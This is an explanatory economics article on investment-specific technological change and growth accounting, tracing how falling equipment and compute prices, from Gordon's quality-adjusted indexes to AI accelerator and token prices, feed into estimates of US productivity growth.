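# Investment-specific technological change and falling compute prices as a source of economic growth

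## How cheaper capital goods can make an economy grow

Investment-specific technological change is progress that lets an economy get more or better capital goods, meaning the machines, vehicles and computers that firms use to produce other things, for the same amount of forgone consumption. It raises output only when firms invest in the new goods, whereas neutral technological change, such as a better way of organising a shift, raises output from the workers and machines a factory already has. To separate the two, economists can estimate how fast capital goods are improving from how fast their prices fall relative to those of consumer goods. Jeremy Greenwood, Zvi Hercowitz and Per Krusell used this method on the postwar United States in 1997 and attributed most of the country's growth to better equipment. The cost of computing has fallen much faster than the price of equipment in general,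 which raises the question of whether it could make growth accelerate.

### Solow's two accounts of progress

Growth here means growth in output per worker, which is the goods and services an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation and divided by the number of workers or the hours they work. Output per worker can rise because each worker has more capital, or because the same capital and labour produce more. Economists use capital's share of income to estimate how much it contributes. Competitive firms rent machines until one more would add only as much to output as it costs to rent, so the income of capital's owners is a guide to what capital adds. Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, use a US labour share of 70%, which leaves 30% for capital. On those figures, 1% more capital, with labour unchanged, raises output by about 0.3%.

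In 1957 the economist Robert Solow used these shares to measure technological progress as a remainder:

progress = growth of (y/l) − α × growth of (k/l)

Here y is output, l is labour, k is capital and α is capital's income share. Suppose α is 0.3, output per worker grows 2% a year and capital per worker grows 3%. Capital then explains 0.3 × 3% = 0.9 percentage points of the growth, and the other 1.1 points count as technological progress. Greenwood and Jovanovic estimate that this progress averaged 0.96% a year in the postwar United States, with a sharp slowdown around 1973. They find it hard to believe that technology stalled in the decades of the personal computer, the mobile phone and the Internet.

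The 1957 method treats all capital alike. A lathe from 1950 becomes more productive each year at the same rate as a lathe fresh from the factory. Solow himself objected to this in 1960, calling it a striking assumption that "old and new capital equipment participate equally in technical progress". Most innovations, he thought, have no effect until somebody buys the equipment that contains them. His 1960 model therefore puts all progress into new machines. The economy divides its output between consumption and investment, and its capital stock changes according to

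dk/dt = q·i − δk

The left-hand side is the speed at which the capital stock, k, grows. Investment, i, is the output that people do not consume, measured in units of consumption goods. Each of those units buys q new machines, and δ is the fraction of the stock that wears out each year.

An economy with 100 machines loses 12.4 of them a year at the 12.4% wear rate that Greenwood and Jovanovic use for equipment. If people invest 15 units of consumption and q is 1, they add 15 machines and the stock grows by 2.6. If q is 1.04, the same 15 units buy 15.6 machines and the stock grows by 3.2. The stock grows nearly a quarter faster without people giving up any more consumption.

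A "machine" in this equation is a unit of productive capacity, so q rises both when an existing model becomes cheaper to build and when a better model sells at the old price. Fisher points out in *The new view of growth and business cycles* that these two changes have the same economic effect.

### Reading progress from prices

Nobody observes q directly, but competition ties it to something that statisticians can observe. If one unit of consumption can become q machines, then a machine costs 1/q units of consumption to make. A manufacturer who charged more would lose customers to rivals, and one who charged less would do better making consumer goods. So the relative price of equipment, the price of new machines divided by the price of consumption goods, is

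p = 1/q

If one unit of forgone consumption buys one machine this year and 1.04 machines next year, q has grown 4%, and the price of a machine has fallen from 1 unit of consumption to about 0.96. Fisher gives the example of trading restaurant meals for a machine that makes bicycles. A buyer would have given up fewer meals in 1998 than in 1958 for the same bicycle-making capacity.

Greenwood and Jovanovic find that the relative price of equipment in the United States fell about 4% a year over the postwar period, so q grew about 4% a year. Solow's 1957 model cannot represent this decline. Its single good can be either consumed or installed as capital, so the relative price of machines is constant.

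Inferring q from p depends on competition. If equipment makers' profit margins shrink, p falls even if technology has not changed. Economies of scale could have a similar effect. Fisher took that possibility seriously because equipment prices have tended to fall most when investment was booming, as they would if larger production runs cut costs. He judged that the evidence so far favoured technology as the explanation.

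In the 1960 model, there is no gain without investment. If i is zero, the term q·i is zero however large q becomes, and the capital stock wears away. Real factories can become more productive without new equipment. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite a cotton mill, Lawrence no. 2, that added no new equipment between 1836 and 1856 and still raised output per hour by 2.3% a year, presumably because its workers got better at running it. Growth calculations therefore keep a separate term for neutral progress.

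Statisticians also have to count capital in quality-adjusted units. They add each year's investment to the stock at that year's q and subtract the wear since then. With wear at 12.4% a year, about 29% of the capacity bought ten years ago survives. If q has grown 4% a year, a unit of consumption also bought only about two-thirds as much capacity then as it does now. So a unit invested ten years ago contributes roughly a fifth as much to today's capital stock as a unit invested today. A stock measured this way grows faster than the conventional one, so more of the growth in output is attributed to capital.

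Investment-specific technological change does not explain the productivity slowdown that began around 1973. When Greenwood and Jovanovic accounted for the faster-growing capital stock, the slowdown in the growth that capital and labor could not explain became even larger. They attribute it to the years firms need to adopt new technologies and learn to use them well.

### Correcting prices for quality

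All of this requires measuring the price of capital goods at constant quality, which sticker prices don't do. If this year's tractor costs 10% more than last year's but does 25% more work, the price per unit of work has fallen 12%, even though an index of sticker prices shows an increase.

Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell took their equipment prices from the economist Robert Gordon, who had rebuilt the American figures product by product. *Introduction and Summary of Findings* (Gordon, 1990) describes an index drawn from 25,650 price quotations. Many came from Sears mail-order catalogues, and others came from *Consumer Reports*, records of what airlines paid for aircraft, and price guides for used tractors.

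Gordon used hedonic regression for goods with many models on sale each year, such as refrigerators and computer processors. This statistical method estimates how a good's price depends on its characteristics, for example how much more buyers pay for an extra cubic foot of refrigerator. The quality-adjusted price change between two years is the change that remains after accounting for differences in those characteristics. Most catalogue goods had too few models for a regression, so for these he compared only models that were identical in both years.

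Gordon treated two capital goods as equivalent if they earned their owner the same revenue after operating costs. An aircraft that burns less fuel is therefore better, even if it flies no faster. He could check his aircraft estimates against the used market, where the prices of individual models corresponded closely to his estimates of their earning power.

The corrected index rose 2.9% a year more slowly than the official one between 1947 and 1983. Over 36 years that difference compounds to a factor of nearly three, and the correction raises the measured growth of real equipment investment from 3.2% to 6.1% a year. The method described above depends on this quality adjustment, because the official figures showed a roughly constant relative price of equipment from 1948 to 1982, and setting q = 1/p with those figures would have shown almost no investment-specific progress.

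Gordon's equipment price index could understate or overstate how much cheaper equipment became relative to consumption. Gordon thought it still missed some improvements, such as the better fuel economy of tractors and diesel engines, which would make the true decline larger. But he did not re-measure the prices of services or of consumer goods like food and clothing. If the official indexes overstate inflation there too, the relative decline was smaller than his numbers imply.

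He also drew a much more modest conclusion about growth than the 1997 study would. His new prices explained only 13% of the 1.34% annual growth that conventional accounting left unexplained, because a lower equipment price index raises measured output, which includes equipment, as well as measured capital. Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell avoid that offset by measuring output in units of consumption.

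### Computing as the extreme case

Computers were among the products with the largest corrections, and they made up a growing share of US equipment spending. Gordon (1990), in *Weighting the Alternative Data Sources into New Price and Output Measures*, puts office and computing machines at 4.0% of that spending in 1947 and 10.2% in 1983.

Computing also permits a more direct quality adjustment, because one can time a machine on a task. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gathered prices and speeds for 253 devices, from early calculating machines to modern servers. One unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. Nordhaus measured early machines by their speed at addition and recent ones by their scores on suites of test programs. Costs include operating costs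 and a yearly charge for owning the machine, assuming interest and depreciation of 10% each and 2,000 hours of use a year. The resulting price per unit of hardware performance leaves out both the cost of software and what software has made possible.

By this measure, the cost of computing, after inflation, fell by a factor of about seven trillion between manual calculation and 2006. Little of that decline happened before the Second World War, and the break in the trend comes around 1944. Nordhaus gives logarithmic rates, which convert to ordinary price declines of about 31% a year from 1945 to 1980 and about 47% a year from 1980 on.

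*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015) updated the series and put the fall in the cost of a standard computation at 53% a year over 1940–2012. The figure makes sense as growth in the computing that a dollar buys, which implies that the price of computing fell about 35% a year. If the price itself had fallen 53% a year for 72 years, it would have shrunk by a factor of more than 10²³, but the paper's own chart, which goes back to 1850, spans only sixteen powers of ten. Read as growth, the figure is also close to the 55% a year that *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001) gave for the growth of computer power between 1940 and 2001. The growth in q and the fall in p are nearly equal for equipment as a whole (4% and 3.8% a year), but they differ widely for computing. On either reading of the 53%, q for computing has grown more than ten times as fast as q for equipment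 in general.

The pace has not been steady since. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) tracks the price-performance of ordinary processors to 2022. The paper reports rates in base-10 logarithms. Converted to percentages, they show that the cost of computation on these chips fell about 36% a year in 2000–2005, 19% a year in the following decade and only 3% a year from 2015 to 2022. Graphics processors, which run most machine learning, did better, with declines of about 28% a year before 2015 and 17% after.

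One of Coyle and Hampton's four benchmarks shows the cost of computation rising about 15% a year after 2015, although chips had not got worse. They suggest that performance was improving more slowly, but also that demand for this kind of computing was rising, partly because of AI, and that there were shortages during the pandemic. So p can move for reasons that have little to do with q, at least for a few years.

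### The elasticity of substitution

An input's contribution to growth is its share of income times its growth rate. When computing gets cheaper, firms use more of it but pay less for each unit, so its share of income could rise or fall. The direction depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%.

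Suppose the price of computing halves relative to wages. With an elasticity of 0.5, firms use about 1.4 times as much computing per worker, and because each unit costs half as much, their spending on it falls by about 30% relative to their wage bill. The extra computing is of limited use to firms because staff, energy and materials are as scarce as before. If this continues, computing's share of income approaches zero, and so does its contribution to growth, however fast chips improve. Nordhaus writes that improvements in information technology would then "eventually be irrelevant to the economy".

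If the elasticity is exactly 1, firms use twice as much computing when its price halves, so their spending on it doesn't change. Computing's share therefore stays constant, and a steady fall in price makes a steady contribution to growth. Economists call this combination of constant growth and constant shares balanced growth. The 1997 calculation assumes this case because its production function fixes every input's share regardless of prices.

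With an elasticity of 2, when the price of computing halves, firms use four times as much of it and their spending on it doubles relative to wages. Each further fall in price then affects a larger share of the economy than the last, so growth speeds up even if the price keeps falling at the same rate.

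## Calculating how much growth cheaper equipment has produced

Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997), in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, calculated that output per hour in the postwar United States would have grown by 0.77% a year if better equipment had been the only source of progress. It actually grew by 1.34% a year, so they attributed 58% of the growth to better equipment. Other economists have used nearly the same equation with different prices, periods and definitions of capital, and their estimates of this share range from 4% to 76%.

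### The 1997 model

Equipment (kₑ), structures (kₛ) and hours of labour (l) together produce output:

y = z · kₑ^αₑ · kₛ^αₛ · l^(1 − αₑ − αₛ)

Here z is the level of neutral technology. The exponents are fixed shares of income, with αₑ going to the owners of equipment, αₛ to the owners of structures and the rest to workers.

Each kind of capital has its own version of Solow's 1960 accumulation equation:

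dkₑ/dt = q·iₑ − δₑ·kₑ

dkₛ/dt = iₛ − δₛ·kₛ

Investment in equipment, iₑ, and in structures, iₛ, are both amounts of forgone consumption. Only the equipment equation contains q, so a unit of forgone consumption always buys the same amount of building. People divide output between consumption and the two kinds of investment:

c + iₑ + iₛ = y

On a balanced growth path, people invest constant fractions of output, so investment grows at the same rate as output, g_y. The stock of structures then grows at g_y too. The stock of equipment grows faster, at g_y + g_q, because each unit of investment also buys more capacity every year. If output grows 1.5% a year and q grows 4%, buildings increase by 1.5% a year and equipment by 5.5%. With hours of work constant, the production function gives

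g_y = g_z + αₑ(g_y + g_q) + αₛ·g_y

and solving for g_y gives

g_y = g_z/(1 − αₑ − αₛ) + αₑ·g_q/(1 − αₑ − αₛ)

The first term is the contribution of neutral progress and the second is the contribution of better equipment. Progress raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in new capital, which raises output again. Dividing by labour's share accounts for this feedback, and with a labour share of 70% it makes every gain about 1.43 times as large.

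Greenwood and Jovanovic use αₑ = 0.17, αₛ = 0.13, g_q = 4% and g_z = 0.38%. Equipment then contributes 0.17 × 4% / 0.70 = 0.97 percentage points a year, and neutral progress contributes 0.38% / 0.70 = 0.54 points. They report these as 63% and 35% of growth. The two shares add to 98%, probably because actual growth was slightly higher than the 1.51% the formula gives.

An extra point of growth in z adds six times as much to output growth as an extra point of growth in q, because z makes all the inputs more productive. Cheaper equipment contributed more to growth only because q grew about ten times as fast as z.

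The 0.38% also depends on the 4%, because Greenwood and Jovanovic used q to construct the stock of equipment. If they had measured a slower fall in equipment prices, they would have found a smaller stock of equipment and more neutral progress. An error in the price index therefore moves the two contributions in opposite directions.

### Official prices and Gordon's prices

Gordon's equipment prices end in 1983. *Investment-specific technological change and growth accounting* (Oulton, 2004) reports that Greenwood and colleagues extended them to 1990 by subtracting about 1.5 percentage points from the annual growth of the official equipment price index. The resulting q grew 3.2% a year between 1954 and 1990.

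Estimates based on official prices attribute a much smaller share of growth to equipment. In *Trend breaks and the long-run implications of investment-specific technological progress*, Moura (2021) kept the 1997 formula and income shares but used official prices for 1950–2019. He found that q grew 2.1% a year and that equipment accounted for 32% of growth. The economist Karl Whelan, also using official prices, had estimated equipment's share at 25% in 2003.

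Moura then split the period at the end of 1977, where a statistical test found a break in both kinds of progress. Equipment accounts for 4% of growth before the break and 76% after it. Its contribution rose from about 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year, while that of neutral progress fell from 2.3 to 0.2. Much of the rise in equipment's share comes from the fall in neutral progress. If neutral progress had kept its earlier pace, the same gains from equipment would have made up only a quarter of growth after 1977.

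The 4% is doubtful because it relies on official prices from decades when, as Gordon found, those prices missed a lot of quality improvement. Cummins and Violante (2002), in *Investment-Specific Technical Change in the US (1947–2000)*, extended Gordon's work by estimating how his price for each type of equipment had related to the official one. For computers and software they used the official prices, which they considered more reliable than an extrapolation. They found that q grew 4% a year over the whole period and more than 6% a year in the 1990s. They too found an acceleration, but from a much higher starting rate than Moura's 0.4%.

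Their method works only if official statisticians kept missing quality improvements after 1983 in the same way as before. Gourio and Rognlie (2020), in *Capital Heterogeneity and Investment Prices*, doubt this because the statisticians have refined their investment prices considerably. They think it is unclear whether these prices are still less accurate than consumer prices. If they are right, Gordon's prices are the better guide to the early postwar decades and official prices to the recent ones, and equipment would have made a substantial contribution to growth in both periods.

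### How much weight to give computers

Cummins and Violante attribute most of the acceleration in q to a shift in spending towards computers, software and communications equipment. The average price of capital goods depends heavily on how much weight these few products get. In the official data that Gourio and Rognlie use, the price of computers relative to consumption has fallen by a factor of about 3,000 since 1970, while the relative prices of many other kinds of equipment have barely changed. Computers made up 3.5% of investment spending over 1970–2017 but caused more than half of the fall in the average price of investment goods. Without computers, communications equipment and software, the average price would not have fallen.

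Gourio and Rognlie's paper, which is still preliminary, extends the growth formula to any number of capital goods:

g_Y − g_L = (g_A − Σ αᵢ·g_pᵢ) / α_L

The left-hand side is growth in output per worker. On the right, g_A is neutral progress, α_L is labour's share of income, αᵢ is the share that goes to capital good i, and g_pᵢ is the growth rate of that good's relative price. When that price falls, g_pᵢ is negative, which adds to growth. If equipment is the only good whose price changes, the equation reduces to the 1997 formula.

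The weight on each price is the good's income share, its rental cost as a fraction of output. Many economists have instead used the investment price index from the national accounts, which weights goods by spending on new ones and so gives too much weight to goods that wear out quickly.

Suppose a firm owns $100 of computers and $1,000 of buildings, and the interest rate is 8%. Computers wear out at 30% a year and their price falls 15%. Buildings wear out at 3% and their price rises 1%. The computers' yearly rental cost is $53 (interest, wear and the fall in price) and the buildings' is $100, so computers are 35% of the total. Now suppose the economy grows 3% a year and the firm invests enough for the value of its computers and of its buildings to grow at the same rate. It spends $48 a year on new computers and $50 on new buildings, so computers are 49% of its investment. Computers are a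 larger share of investment than of rental cost because most of the yearly cost of a building is interest, which doesn't count as investment.

From 1970 to 2017, the relative price of capital fell 1.02% a year using spending weights and 0.41% using rental weights. Switching from spending to rental weights lowers the estimated contribution of this decline to growth from 0.52 to 0.21 percentage points a year, or from 44% to 17% of the total annual growth of 1.19%.

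This criticism applies less to the 1997 result than to studies that use one price index for all capital. Greenwood and colleagues had already separated equipment from structures and weighted equipment by its income share, and Gourio and Rognlie acknowledge that this reduces the error. The 17% is also low because it comes from official prices and covers all private capital, including houses and other buildings that became more expensive.

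### More expensive buildings

The 1997 model assumes that the price of structures stays constant relative to consumption. In official US data, relative to the general price level, structures cost 81% more in 2020 than in 1970, while equipment cost 70% less. With the 1997 income shares, Gourio and Rognlie's formula implies that cheaper equipment added about 0.58 percentage points a year to growth and more expensive structures reduced it by about 0.22 points.

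Choi and Lee (2026), in *Equipment, Structures, and the Limits of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, find both a larger gain, 1.32 points a year since 1970, and a larger loss, 0.50 points. In their model, research also needs equipment and buildings, so the prices of both affect how quickly new ideas arrive. Of the loss, 0.38 points come from firms using fewer structures in ordinary production, 0.06 from the higher cost of research facilities, and 0.06 from the economy having fewer resources to spend on innovation. The net gain of 0.82 points is 56% of the growth in their model, and they attribute the rest to population growth.

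Choi and Lee estimate that falling productivity in the construction industry explains about half of the rise in the relative price of construction from 1996 to 2020. Productivity in US construction fell 0.55% a year between 1987 and 2024, while productivity in private business as a whole rose 0.89% a year.

The price index may also miss some of the ways new buildings are better than old ones, the same problem Gordon found with equipment. Choi and Lee take an upper bound of about 0.5 percentage points a year for this error from other research. Correcting for an error that large would halve the loss, to about 0.25 points.

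Assuming fixed income shares could also exaggerate the loss, because it limits how far firms can avoid expensive buildings. When Choi and Lee let firms substitute more freely, the loss fell to about 0.4 points. In all these versions, the loss is much smaller than the gain from equipment. But subtracting it from Gourio and Rognlie's 0.21 points would be wrong, because their price index already includes buildings.

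### What counts as output

Another disagreement is about how to count new machines as output. Charles Hulten, in a 1992 study using Gordon's prices, replaced the 1997 paper's equation for dividing output with

c + q·iₑ + iₛ = y

If people give up ten units of consumption for equipment in each of two years, and q rises 4% from the first year to the second, equipment output in the 1997 model is ten in both years. In Hulten's equation it rises to 10.4, because he counts the machines at constant quality. This increase in measured output is the offset that left Gordon with such a small effect on unexplained growth.

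Greenwood and colleagues attributed this equation to Dale Jorgenson, a leading figure in growth accounting, and argued that his approach understates the role of equipment. As a description of what an economy can produce, the equation wrongly implies that one unit of consumption always exchanges for one quality-adjusted machine, so the relative price of equipment could never fall.

Oulton replied that Jorgenson never relied on that equation. Jorgenson started from the fact that the value of output equals the payments to workers and owners of capital. He then measured output growth as the average growth of different goods, weighted by each good's share of spending, which allows relative prices to change.

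Oulton also showed that the 1997 model fits into Jorgenson's framework. In that framework, the model has two industries, one making consumer goods and the other making equipment. Both combine capital and labour in the same way, but their productivity grows at different rates. Neutral progress is productivity growth in the consumer industry, and the growth of q is productivity growth in the equipment industry minus that in the consumer industry. On the 1997 figures, productivity grew 0.39% a year in consumer goods and 3.60% in equipment.

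The two approaches use these facts to answer different questions. Growth accountants ask how much of the economy's current productivity growth comes from equipment, so they weight g_q by equipment's share of spending, which was 7.3% in the 1997 data. Greenwood and colleagues ask how much equipment adds to long-run growth in consumption, including the effect of the extra investment it leads to. Their weight is equipment's income share, 17%. Oulton calculated both answers with two sets of prices:

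| Prices and period | Equipment's share of productivity growth | Equipment's share of long-run consumption growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 paper's prices, 1954–1990 | 38% | 58% |
| Official prices, 1958–1996 | 26% | 37% |

The choice of data and the choice of method seem to matter about equally in Oulton's figures, although he concluded that the data matter more. Changing the prices lowers the 58% estimate to 37%, and changing the question lowers it to 38%. Cummins and Violante found an even wider gap between methods using a single set of prices. Better equipment and software explained about 20% of GDP growth in conventional accounting and 60% of labour productivity growth in a model like the 1997 one. Part of that gap is because GDP growth also includes growth in hours worked.

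The 1997 question is more useful for judging what a lasting fall in equipment prices does to growth. But the answer is only reliable if the two industries combine capital and labour in the same way. If equipment makers use more capital per worker than other firms, rising wages increase their costs by less, so equipment becomes relatively cheaper even when productivity grows equally fast everywhere. Economists who infer q from prices will mistake this for technological progress.

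### The slowdown after 1973

The model's results are especially hard to explain for the years after 1973. In the 1997 estimates, neutral technology improves until the early 1970s and then declines. Taken literally, this means that Americans became worse at using their machines and labour while the machines were improving faster.

Measurement error could be part of the explanation. Moura points out that if economists overestimate how fast equipment improves, they overestimate the growth of the capital stock and so underestimate neutral progress. Hornstein and Krusell suggest that faster technological change can make statisticians miss more improvements in quality. Like Greenwood and Jovanovic, they also point to the time firms need to learn how to use new equipment.

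Greenwood and Jovanovic simulated this kind of learning. In their model, a new plant takes about 15 years to reach full productivity when q grows 4% a year. Faster progress makes new equipment less familiar, so its users have more to learn. New technology takes about 25 years to reach half of its potential users, although learning gets easier as more plants adopt it.

They then modeled the arrival of information technology as a rise in g_q from 3.5% to 5% a year. On a balanced growth path, with the 20% capital share they used, this would raise growth from about 0.9% to 1.25% a year. But productivity stalled at first and took about 30 years to get back to where it would have been without the new technology. When they removed the learning effects, it took about 20 years. When they removed the slow spread of the technology instead, the slowdown remained but was much weaker.

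Studies provide evidence for both kinds of delay. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite a study of 2,000 firms in which learning raised a plant's productivity by 15% over its first 14 years. Another study, of 265 innovations, found that an innovation took an average of 41 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual use. Diesel locomotives took 12 years and steam locomotives took 54.

The simulation may understate the cost of learning, because its plants learn without using labour or materials. Real firms spend money on training and reorganisation, which national accounts treat as a business expense rather than investment. Greenwood and Jovanovic suggest such costs may amount to 10% of GDP. If firms spent unusually heavily on learning to use computers after 1973, official figures would have understated output growth in those years.

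The simulation shows that faster progress in equipment could have caused a long slowdown, but not that it did. Greenwood and Jovanovic chose how fast the technology spreads instead of deriving it from firms' decisions, and the 30-year delay depends partly on that choice.

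## Calculating what falling compute prices add to growth

The growth formula for cheaper equipment also applies to computing. Each year's contribution is compute's share of income times the fall in its price, divided by labour's share. If compute earns 1% of income, labour earns 60% and the price of compute falls 27% a year, the falling price adds about half a percentage point to annual growth. Other published prices and shares give anything from a few tenths of a point to almost four points, mainly because "the price of compute" can mean several things.

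### Three prices of compute

A firm can buy an accelerator (a chip that trains or runs AI models), rent one by the hour, or pay for the output of a model that runs on it. These three prices can move differently.

For purchases, Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, estimated a quality-adjusted price with the same kind of hedonic regression that Gordon used for computers. They took the release prices of accelerators launched since 2013 and related them to three characteristics. Apart from a constant and an error term, their first regression was

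log(price) = year effect + 0.29 log(performance) + 1.55 log(memory) − 0.60 log(power use)

A chip with twice the memory of an otherwise identical chip sold for about 2.9 times as much, while doubling operations per second raised the price by only 22%. The year effect is how much more or less a chip with the same characteristics cost in a given year than in 2019. Rerunning the regression without the most overpriced tenth of the chips gives an index that fell from 10.7 in 2013 to 0.34 in 2024, a drop of 97%, or about 27% a year.

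The average combines a fall of 33% a year before 2019 with a fall of 19% a year after. The later fall is less certain. The regression used only 53 chips, and when Luduvice and Pinheiro controlled for performance alone, they found no fall between 2019 and 2024. Nearly all of the recent decline comes from newer chips having much more memory, which buyers have been willing to pay a lot for. Release prices also don't include any later markup or discount.

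In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimated how much computing American data centres provide. They started from projections of electricity use, worked out how many hours that electricity could run each type of chip, and multiplied the hours by rental rates. On these estimates, spending on AI compute grew 142% in 2025, to $219 billion, while computing capacity grew 214%, so the price of a unit of computing fell 23% (2.42 / 3.14 = 0.77). The same calculation for 2024 gives a 21% fall.

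Korinek and McKelvey held the rent on each chip constant, so these figures don't measure changes in it. The whole decline comes from data centres adopting newer chips that cost less to rent for the same performance. If rents on every chip had risen 20% in a year, the price of computing would have fallen only about 6%. Korinek and McKelvey mention rising compute prices in 2026 but give no figures.

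The third price, for AI output of a fixed quality, has fallen much faster. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that quality-adjusted AI output grew 2,271% in 2025. Spending 2.42 times as much bought 23.7 times the output, so the implied price fell 90%. That decline reflects better algorithms as well as better chips.

They reached this figure by assuming that half of all computing runs models for users and half goes into developing new ones. For the first half, they tracked the cheapest model available at each level of benchmark performance. Its price per token (a fragment of a word) fell 97% a year, but answers got about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of an answer fell 94%. For the second half, they used an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard falls by about two-thirds a year.

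Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, found a much slower decline. In a preliminary study of models released between March 2023 and March 2026, they estimate that the launch price per token of leading models fell 24.5% a year. After adjusting for the models' scores on an index of capabilities, they estimate that it fell 38.5% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 56%.

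The two studies describe different customers. Someone who needs the same task done every year can keep switching to cheaper models and sees roughly the 94% decline, while a customer who always buys the newest model pays nearly as much as before but gets a better product. It is hard to say how much better. Bontadini and colleagues treat a model with a 10% higher score as 10% more valuable, but the index isn't guaranteed to track value that way.

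### What each price implies for growth

Prices are falling so fast that the formula has to use changes in their logarithms. Halving a price lowers its natural log by 0.69, and a 90% fall lowers it by 2.3. The table assumes income shares of 1% for compute and 60% for labour.

| Price | Yearly fall | Added to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing, 2024–2025 (Korinek and McKelvey) | 22% | 0.4 points |
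| Accelerators, 2013–2024 (Luduvice and Pinheiro) | 27% | 0.5 points |
| Leading AI models, adjusted for capability (Bontadini and colleagues) | 38.5% | 0.8 points |
| AI output of fixed quality (Korinek and McKelvey) | 90% | 3.8 points |

The last figure is too high to describe growth so far. US real GDP grew 2.2% over the year to the end of 2025, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Delay could explain some of the gap, because the formula includes the extra investment that higher output makes possible, and that investment takes years. The averaging method also has a small effect. Korinek and McKelvey averaged the growth of the two kinds of AI output, but the formula requires averaging the logarithms of their price declines, which gives a fall of 87% and a contribution of 3.4 points.

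A more important reason is that a 90% fall in the cost of reaching a benchmark score may be worth less to a business than a 90% fall in the price of something it already buys. Korinek and McKelvey point out that people use overpowered models for simple tasks and use AI for tasks where it helps only slightly. They treat full pass-through of quality improvements into final output as an upper bound. It would have added two percentage points to real GDP in 2024 and four in 2025.

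### How much of national income goes to compute

Korinek and McKelvey's $219 billion is about 0.7% of US GDP. They value computing at its rental cost, which is close to the measure used in the formula, although rents also cover electricity. Luduvice and Pinheiro's model puts AI capital's share of income at 1.3% and labour's at 68.4%. Combining each study's share with its own price for hardware gives a contribution to growth of 0.3 percentage points a year for Korinek and McKelvey and 0.6 for Luduvice and Pinheiro.

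National accounts don't report this share directly. Bontadini and colleagues treat AI as a combination of software, data and compute, which the accounts record separately. They find that the share of US income going to software and related research has risen sharply since 2017, but mostly in industries that produce software. In the rest of the economy, the share going to digital capital has risen only modestly.

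Part of that contrast comes from accounting. Statisticians count the servers a bank buys as the bank's capital. If the bank rents the same computing from a cloud provider, they count the rent as a running cost and attribute the capital income to the provider. When Bontadini and colleagues added cloud payments back, digital capital's share outside the software industry rose noticeably, although they couldn't separate AI from ordinary cloud computing. At the national level, renting mostly moves capital income from one industry to another. But if cloud providers earn monopoly profits, the national total will overstate how much computing contributes to production.

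The income share and the price decline also have to be for the same product. The 90% decline is in the price of AI output, so it shouldn't be multiplied by the share of income that goes to chips. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI software and services earned $72 billion worldwide in 2025. Even if American customers had paid all of it, that would be only 0.24% of US GDP, and the 90% decline would add 0.9 points to growth rather than 3.8. Korinek and McKelvey estimate $164 billion for the United States alone. Their figure is higher because they estimate the value of AI services from the computing used for them, and it includes services that companies give away.

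### When the share does not stay constant

The formula assumes a constant income share, but spending on AI compute rose from about 0.3% of GDP in 2024 to 0.7% in 2025. With the price of rented computing falling 22% a year, the contribution to growth would be 0.1 percentage points at the 2024 share and 0.3 at the 2025 share.

Estimates from older data put the elasticity of substitution below 1, although the rising share might suggest that it is above 1. Bontadini and colleagues used data from 1998 to 2019 on nine industries in 12 countries, and found an elasticity of about 0.6 between labour and information technology when the price of the technology changes. In their simulation, a 10% yearly fall in that price eliminates the technology's share of income within 30 years. But their data mostly predate modern AI and exclude the information industry, and they think the accounting for cloud services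 biases such estimates downwards.

Spending on computing can also rise quickly when the elasticity is below 1. New uses for AI increase demand for computing at any price, and companies train models now in the hope of selling the models' services later. Two years of rising spending can't separate these explanations from substitution.

Short-lived hardware also complicates the calculation, because replacement spending counts toward GDP but only maintains capacity. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI capital wears out or becomes obsolete at 25% a year, while Luduvice and Pinheiro use 2.8% for structures. At those rates, a trillion dollars of AI hardware would need $250 billion of replacement spending a year, compared with $28 billion for the same value of buildings.

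Rice (2026), in *The macroeconomics of AI capacity*, used a growth model with both AI hardware and conventional capital. After a disturbance, AI capacity gets halfway back to its normal level in about seven quarters, while conventional capital takes roughly a decade to adjust. Modest changes in spending can cause large swings in measured AI investment even when the stock of hardware barely changes, so a year of booming investment is weak evidence that capacity will keep growing at the same pace. Rice also found that cutting hardware depreciation by two percentage points a quarter improves welfare by as much as a permanent 0.36% rise in consumption.

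Building data centres also raises GDP directly, through demand. Wachter and Wachter report that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in late 2025, or roughly 0.4 points. This is close to some of the estimates above but has a different cause. A new data centre counts as output when a company builds it, even if nobody uses it. Construction adds to growth only while it is increasing. If companies spent the same amount in 2027 as in 2026, construction would add nothing to growth that year, but cheaper chips would still make each dollar of investment more productive.

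### A model with AI as a separate input

Luduvice and Pinheiro also built a model of the US economy in which AI's share of income can change. In the model, firms combine skilled workers with equipment, and then combine the result with AI capital. The elasticity of substitution at this second step is 0.89, so AI and the mix of skilled labour and equipment are mild complements.

In this model, halving the price of AI capital eventually raises output by 1.0%. Firms accumulate 89% more of it, which makes skilled workers and equipment more productive. The effect is modest because AI capital accounts for only 1.3% of income. The simple formula gives a larger gain, 1.3%, partly because it leaves out the decline in AI's income share as AI gets cheaper. If prices fall 27% a year, they halve about every 2.2 years, so the model's result amounts to about 0.45 percentage points of growth a year.

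Luduvice and Pinheiro then doubled AI's weight in production instead, from 2.4% to 4.8% of the mix of AI, skilled labour and equipment. Output fell by 1.9% because production depended more on AI, which is scarce, and less on skilled workers and equipment, which are plentiful. Firms eventually accumulate 81% more AI capital, but it is expensive, wears out quickly and displaces other equipment. If the price of AI also halves, the two effects on output cancel out.

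This result doesn't mean that wider use of AI would generally reduce output, because the experiment changes the production method without making it any better. A firm free to choose would keep the old method. Luduvice and Pinheiro suggest that the change could represent chief executives promoting wider adoption of AI, which fits the result best if the executives are mistaken. It could also represent AI becoming able to do more tasks, but firms would then presumably switch only where AI did the work more cheaply.

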